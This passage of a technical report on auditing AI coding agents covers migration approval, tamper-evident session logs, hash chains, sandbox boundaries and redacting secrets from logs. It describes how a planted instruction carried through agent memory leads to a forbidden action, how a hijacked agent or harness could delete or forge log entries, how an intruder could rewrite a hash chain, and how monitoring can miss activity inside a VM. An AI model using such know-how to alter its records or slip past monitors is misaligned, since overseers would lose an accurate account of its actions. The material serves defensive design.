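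For the orders migration, the reviewer needs to know which other programs use the "total" column. The finance team's monthly report might use it, and a test of the invoicing app wouldn't show that the report had broken. The database's owner would be a better reviewer than the engineer on duty. If no one person knows enough, the company could require approval from both the database's owner and someone who knows the invoicing code.

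The person who requested the work usually shouldn't be the only reviewer, because they want it finished and may share the agent's misunderstanding. Until October 2023, a required reviewer on GitHub could start a deployment and approve it themselves. GitHub's *Actions* (2023) announced an option that stops whoever started a deployment from approving it, but teams have to turn it on. If a coding agent starts the deployment under its own account, the developer who gave the agent the task could presumably still approve it, so the team needs its own rule for that case.

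Thakker recommends separate permissions for proposing and applying a change, and the same review for an agent's infrastructure changes as for a person's. This works well in a company with experienced reviewers but is harder on a service like Replit, where the user who approves a migration may have chosen the service because they don't know how databases work. Anthropic chose fixed limits for Cowork's users for a similar reason. When the approver lacks this knowledge, the gate should block changes that destroy data unless the service has a tested way to restore it, and describe the rest in terms the user can check, such as how many customer records will change.

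## What the log must record and who may write to it

Suppose the finance team's report comes out wrong a month after the column is renamed. An investigator has to work out from the systems' records who asked for the work, which agent did it, what the agent had read, what the reviewer approved, what ran, and what it returned. The main source is usually the session log, an append-only record of each model call, tool call and result in one agent run.

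### A record for one migration

The broker could answer these questions for the migration in a single record. The names and values here are fictional.

| Question | Field | Sample value |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | Person | maya.chen |
| | Origin of the task | Public issue 318, from an outside account |
| Which agent acted? | Agent and session | invoice-agent 2.4, session s-7f21 |
| What had it read? | Sources | Issue 318, two comments, six project files, with the author and hash of each |
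| What did the reviewer approve? | Request | Rename "total" to "total_before_tax" in the production orders table |
| | Hash of the full request | 9c41…e7 |
| | Evidence shown | Trial on that morning's copy: 48,000 orders with a total before and after |
| | Approver | tomas.reyes, database owner, 14:05, one use within an hour |
| What ran? | Hash of the executed request | 9c41…e7 |
| | Credential | "orders-migration" (the name only) |
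| What came back? | Result | Success at 14:07, 48,000 orders with a total |

The record needs to name both Maya and the agent. Otherwise, it could look as though Maya had run the migration herself, or nobody could tell whose permissions the agent had used or who could explain the task.

The log also needs to record the exact request. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, proposed practices for identifying agents and controlling their access. A working group at the IETF, which develops internet standards, has since adopted the proposal. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the proposal's seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. With only those fields, a harmless rename could look the same in the log as one that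 empties the column.

The broker must log the approval before the migration and the result afterwards. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (2026), an individual's IETF draft rather than an agreed standard, uses two signed records for this, one covering the request as authorised and the other the request as sent. An approval with no matching second record would suggest that the migration failed or stopped halfway.

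*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues that harm comes from a sequence of steps, so a log has to preserve what the agent retrieved as well as what it did. The agent's sources are easy to leave out because reading a comment changes nothing by itself.

This sequence can extend over several sessions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an agent reads a web page containing a planted instruction. The page is so long that the harness condenses the conversation and drops one of the user's restrictions. The agent saves some of the page to its memory, and a later session loads it and takes a forbidden action. The later session's log would show a memory entry but no web page, so the log also has to record where each memory came from and what the harness dropped. This adds little overhead. The same paper cites a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes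 per event for an action log protected by a hash chain, a method described below.

### Keeping the agent away from the log

A hijacked agent that can edit the log can delete the comment that misled it or add an approval that nobody gave. The log therefore must be stored outside the agent's runtime, and no code the agent runs should be able to change or delete existing entries. Claude Code's plaintext record in the user's home directory doesn't meet this standard, because an agent running as the user can normally edit it unless a sandbox blocks it.

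In Managed Agents, Anthropic keeps the session log outside both the sandbox and the harness, so it survives a crash in either. The harness adds an event to the log at each step. The log keeps the full history even when the harness shortens the prompt, so an investigator could see text that Claude no longer had in its prompt.

Anthropic designed the log mainly so that sessions could recover from failures, and doesn't mention hashes or signatures when describing it. The harness writes the events, so a bug or break-in there could produce a false record, which the log would preserve as reliably as a true one.

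Most agents probably have this weakness. *Hearsay* (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in all of them. It also ran five harnesses on fourteen tasks, and asked models from three vendors and a panel of people to answer questions about the runs from the records. Readers could identify what had gone wrong in up to nine runs in ten, but even the best reader noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made to the records. The researchers could check a record properly once the sandbox also kept its own ledger of messages between the harness and the model, because comparing the two showed what the harness had left out or added.

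A harness's record of an approval needs the same caution. Zhao describes an invented firm whose policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment through a central authorisation server. For one email, the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under a user's account, but the server had no record of an approval. Zhao counts this as a violation, provided the server's log is complete. For the migration, the approval service itself should record the approval, since a note in the harness's log that the user agreed wouldn't be enough.

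### A hash chain of four entries

Keeping the log on another machine protects it from the agent but not from an intruder or administrator on that machine. A hash chain makes their changes easier to detect, because each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

*L*ᵢ = H(*L*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ),

where *e*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*, *L*ᵢ is its hash, ‖ means joining two pieces of data, and *L*₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose the migration produces four entries, and somebody later replaces the approver's name in the second, turning *e*₂ into *e*₂′. An auditor who recalculates the chain from the beginning gets these results:

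| Entry | Stored hash | Recalculated hash | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent requests the migration | *L*₁ | H(*L*₀ ‖ *e*₁) = *L*₁ | Yes |
| 2. The reviewer approves it | *L*₂ | H(*L*₁ ‖ *e*₂′) = *L*₂′ | No |
| 3. The broker runs it | *L*₃ | H(*L*₂′ ‖ *e*₃) = *L*₃′ | No |
| 4. The database returns the result | *L*₄ | H(*L*₃′ ‖ *e*₄) = *L*₄′ | No |

Entries 3 and 4 fail even though their content is unchanged. If the intruder replaces only the second stored hash with *L*₂′, entry 2 passes but entry 3 still fails.

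However, the hash function is public, and calculating a hash requires no secret. An intruder who can write to the whole file can store *L*₂′, *L*₃′ and *L*₄′ in place of the original hashes. Every entry then matches, and an auditor who has only this file can't detect the change.

To catch this, the auditor needs something the intruder couldn't rewrite. The logging service could sign *L*₄ with a private key kept on another machine. The signature wouldn't match *L*₄′, and the intruder couldn't make a new one without access to the key. The company could also send *L*₄ to an outside service, where the auditor could see that it differs from *L*₄′. The outside copy also helps if someone deletes the newest entries and restores an earlier hash, whose signature would still be valid.

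*AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a security system for robots controlled by language models, recommends one of these two measures and notes that longer intervals between saves let someone remove more recent history without being detected immediately. For high-risk systems, it suggests saving the latest hash after every privileged action. Production migrations are rare enough to make this practical. CapSeal's prototype keeps a hash chain with optional signatures but no outside copies.

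### Actions that never reached the log

A signed log can pass every integrity check and still be incomplete. In Zhao's example, the agent's log passes but lists only three emails, while the company's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, or a person may have used the account.

Zhao proves that no analysis of the agent's log alone can rule out a missing action. An agent that sends three approved emails and logs them produces the same log as one that also sends an unapproved email without logging it. Any analysis of the log alone must therefore give the same answer in both cases, and that answer is wrong in one of them unless it is "undecidable". Signatures don't help, because the agent's team signs the same three entries either way.

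Zhao also cites an experiment from the *Hearsay* project in which a hash chain over the harness's own log caught none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness caught all 28.

For the migration, the database can keep the second record. The company should compare the database's log of structural changes with the broker's log. A change that appears only in the database's log may have bypassed the broker. One that appears only in the broker's log may have failed, or somebody may have faked the entry. The comparison works only if the database logs every structural change and the people who run the agent can't edit its log. Zhao's proof makes the same assumptions about the second writer, and Zhao hasn't tested the method on real records.

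### Tracekit Box

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system, released in October, that combines the log with the sandbox. Each job runs in a small virtual machine with no network card, so the agent can affect anything outside it only through a few channels that the host controls. The host calls a signer, a separate program that the agent can't reach, to apply a policy and sign the records.

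| Way out | When the signer acts | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| A command started from the host | Decides before the command runs | The command and its settings, then the exit status |
| A network connection | Decides before the host connects | The address and port |
| Use of a secret | Signs a record of the use | The secret's name and the destination |
| A request to a model | Signs a record of the request | The address, status and size |
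| A changed file | Decides before any file reaches the project | The file's path and hash |

The real secrets stay on the host, behind a forwarding proxy like Terok's. If the signer stops responding, the host refuses all further actions. If the host can't save an essential record, it stops the virtual machine and tries to record the loss, so that no one assumes a missing entry means no action took place.

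All 13 end-to-end checks passed on a GitHub-hosted machine. In one, the proxy supplied a secret to its approved destination, and in another it blocked an attempt to send the secret's stand-in value in the wrong part of a request. In a demonstration, a person typed commands that produced 102 signed records, including decisions on seven commands and 39 connections. Anyone with the exported files can verify the records offline.

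Ghosh also ran automated tests that fed unusual input to the code at the boundary. The tests found nine faults, all since fixed. In the most serious, the proxy could have sent a real secret to the wrong site while the record named only the approved one, and that false record would have passed verification.

The system doesn't record what happens inside the virtual machine. If the host starts a script that runs a hundred commands, the log contains one decision for the script and entries for whatever crosses the virtual machine's boundary. The system also controls which addresses the agent contacts, but not what the agent sends them. In a case like GitLost, it would probably record a permitted connection to GitHub and the use of a token, but not the private code in the comment.

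Ghosh reports no tests with a capable agent trying to escape and no measurements of how much each decision slows the work. In all the published records, the signer ran under the same user account as the program that asked it for decisions, so another program under that account could forge a record, although the agent couldn't do so from inside the virtual machine. Ghosh recommends a separate account for the signer and a witness on another machine that countersigns the log. The evidence for the design will remain limited until someone tests that arrangement.

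### When the log shows only an authorised call

A complete and accurate log may still contain no obvious sign of an attack. Anthropic writes that once a planted instruction has led an agent to send data out, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call". In the invoice example, the broker's log would show a permitted query from a genuine session, and GitHub's would show an ordinary pull request from the agent.

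Anthropic concludes that there is no signal to find afterwards, and prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, although this adds delay and misses some attacks. That conclusion is too strong if the log also records what the agent read, because the log would then contain the planted comment. But somebody would need a reason to look for it. If the company uses an agent to search its logs, the comment could mislead that agent too.

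Isolation can also hide an attack while it is happening. Many companies run endpoint detection software, which monitors employees' computers for break-ins. Anthropic's customers found that this software treated Claude Cowork's virtual machine as a single opaque process. Administrators can export Cowork's event logs, but Anthropic acknowledges that retrieving logs later isn't the same as live monitoring. In the theft Microsoft described, the attacker's agent needed only five minutes, so a team that collected its logs every hour would probably have learned of it too late.

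Installing the monitoring software inside the virtual machine wouldn't fully solve this. Ghosh points out that hostile code with administrator rights there could stop the monitor or give it false information. Monitoring at the boundary is harder to defeat, and the team could send those records to its security staff immediately instead of waiting for an export.

### Secrets in the log

A detailed log can collect credentials that an attacker could steal. If a failing test prints a database password, the log keeps it, and more people and programs may be able to read the log than were meant to have access to the database.

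*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often programs print secrets. The researchers sampled 17,022 skills from a public marketplace and ran the suspicious ones with fake credentials. They found 1,371 problems caused by carelessness in 437 skills. Of these problems, 1,007 (73.5%) exposed credentials through output such as printed messages and debugging logs. One skill printed both the access token and the refresh token for a user's account.

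The study measured the output that harnesses pass to the model, so it doesn't show how many audit logs contain secrets. But a session log that saves tool results would receive the same output.

Redaction replaces a secret with a marker before the log stores the text. The program that does this should search for the exact values of known secrets as well as the formats of known keys, because a search for formats alone would miss ordinary passwords. It has to hold those values, so it should run outside the sandbox. Tracekit Box's proxy searches the responses it reads for each secret in its original form and four common encodings. Ghosh found in tests that a marker could combine with neighbouring characters to recreate the secret, and that parts of a secret could survive when the proxy read a response in pieces. Ghosh fixed both faults, but code can still disguise a value. A broker avoids this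 problem for its own credentials by keeping their values out of the sandbox and logging only their names.

Redaction also has to happen before the logging service calculates an entry's hash, because removing a password later would break the chain, just as changing the approver's name did. Alternatively, a team can store tool results separately and put only their hashes in the chain. It can then delete a result that contains a password without breaking the chain, though it loses that piece of evidence.

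Someone can recover a short password from an ordinary hash by hashing likely guesses until one matches. Tracekit reduces this risk in its exported records by protecting details such as secret uses and model calls with a keyed hash, which can't be calculated without a secret key. *AuthGuard-R* adds that a hash chain doesn't keep a log confidential, and recommends encrypting sensitive fields, limiting who can read them, and keeping only what an investigation needs.
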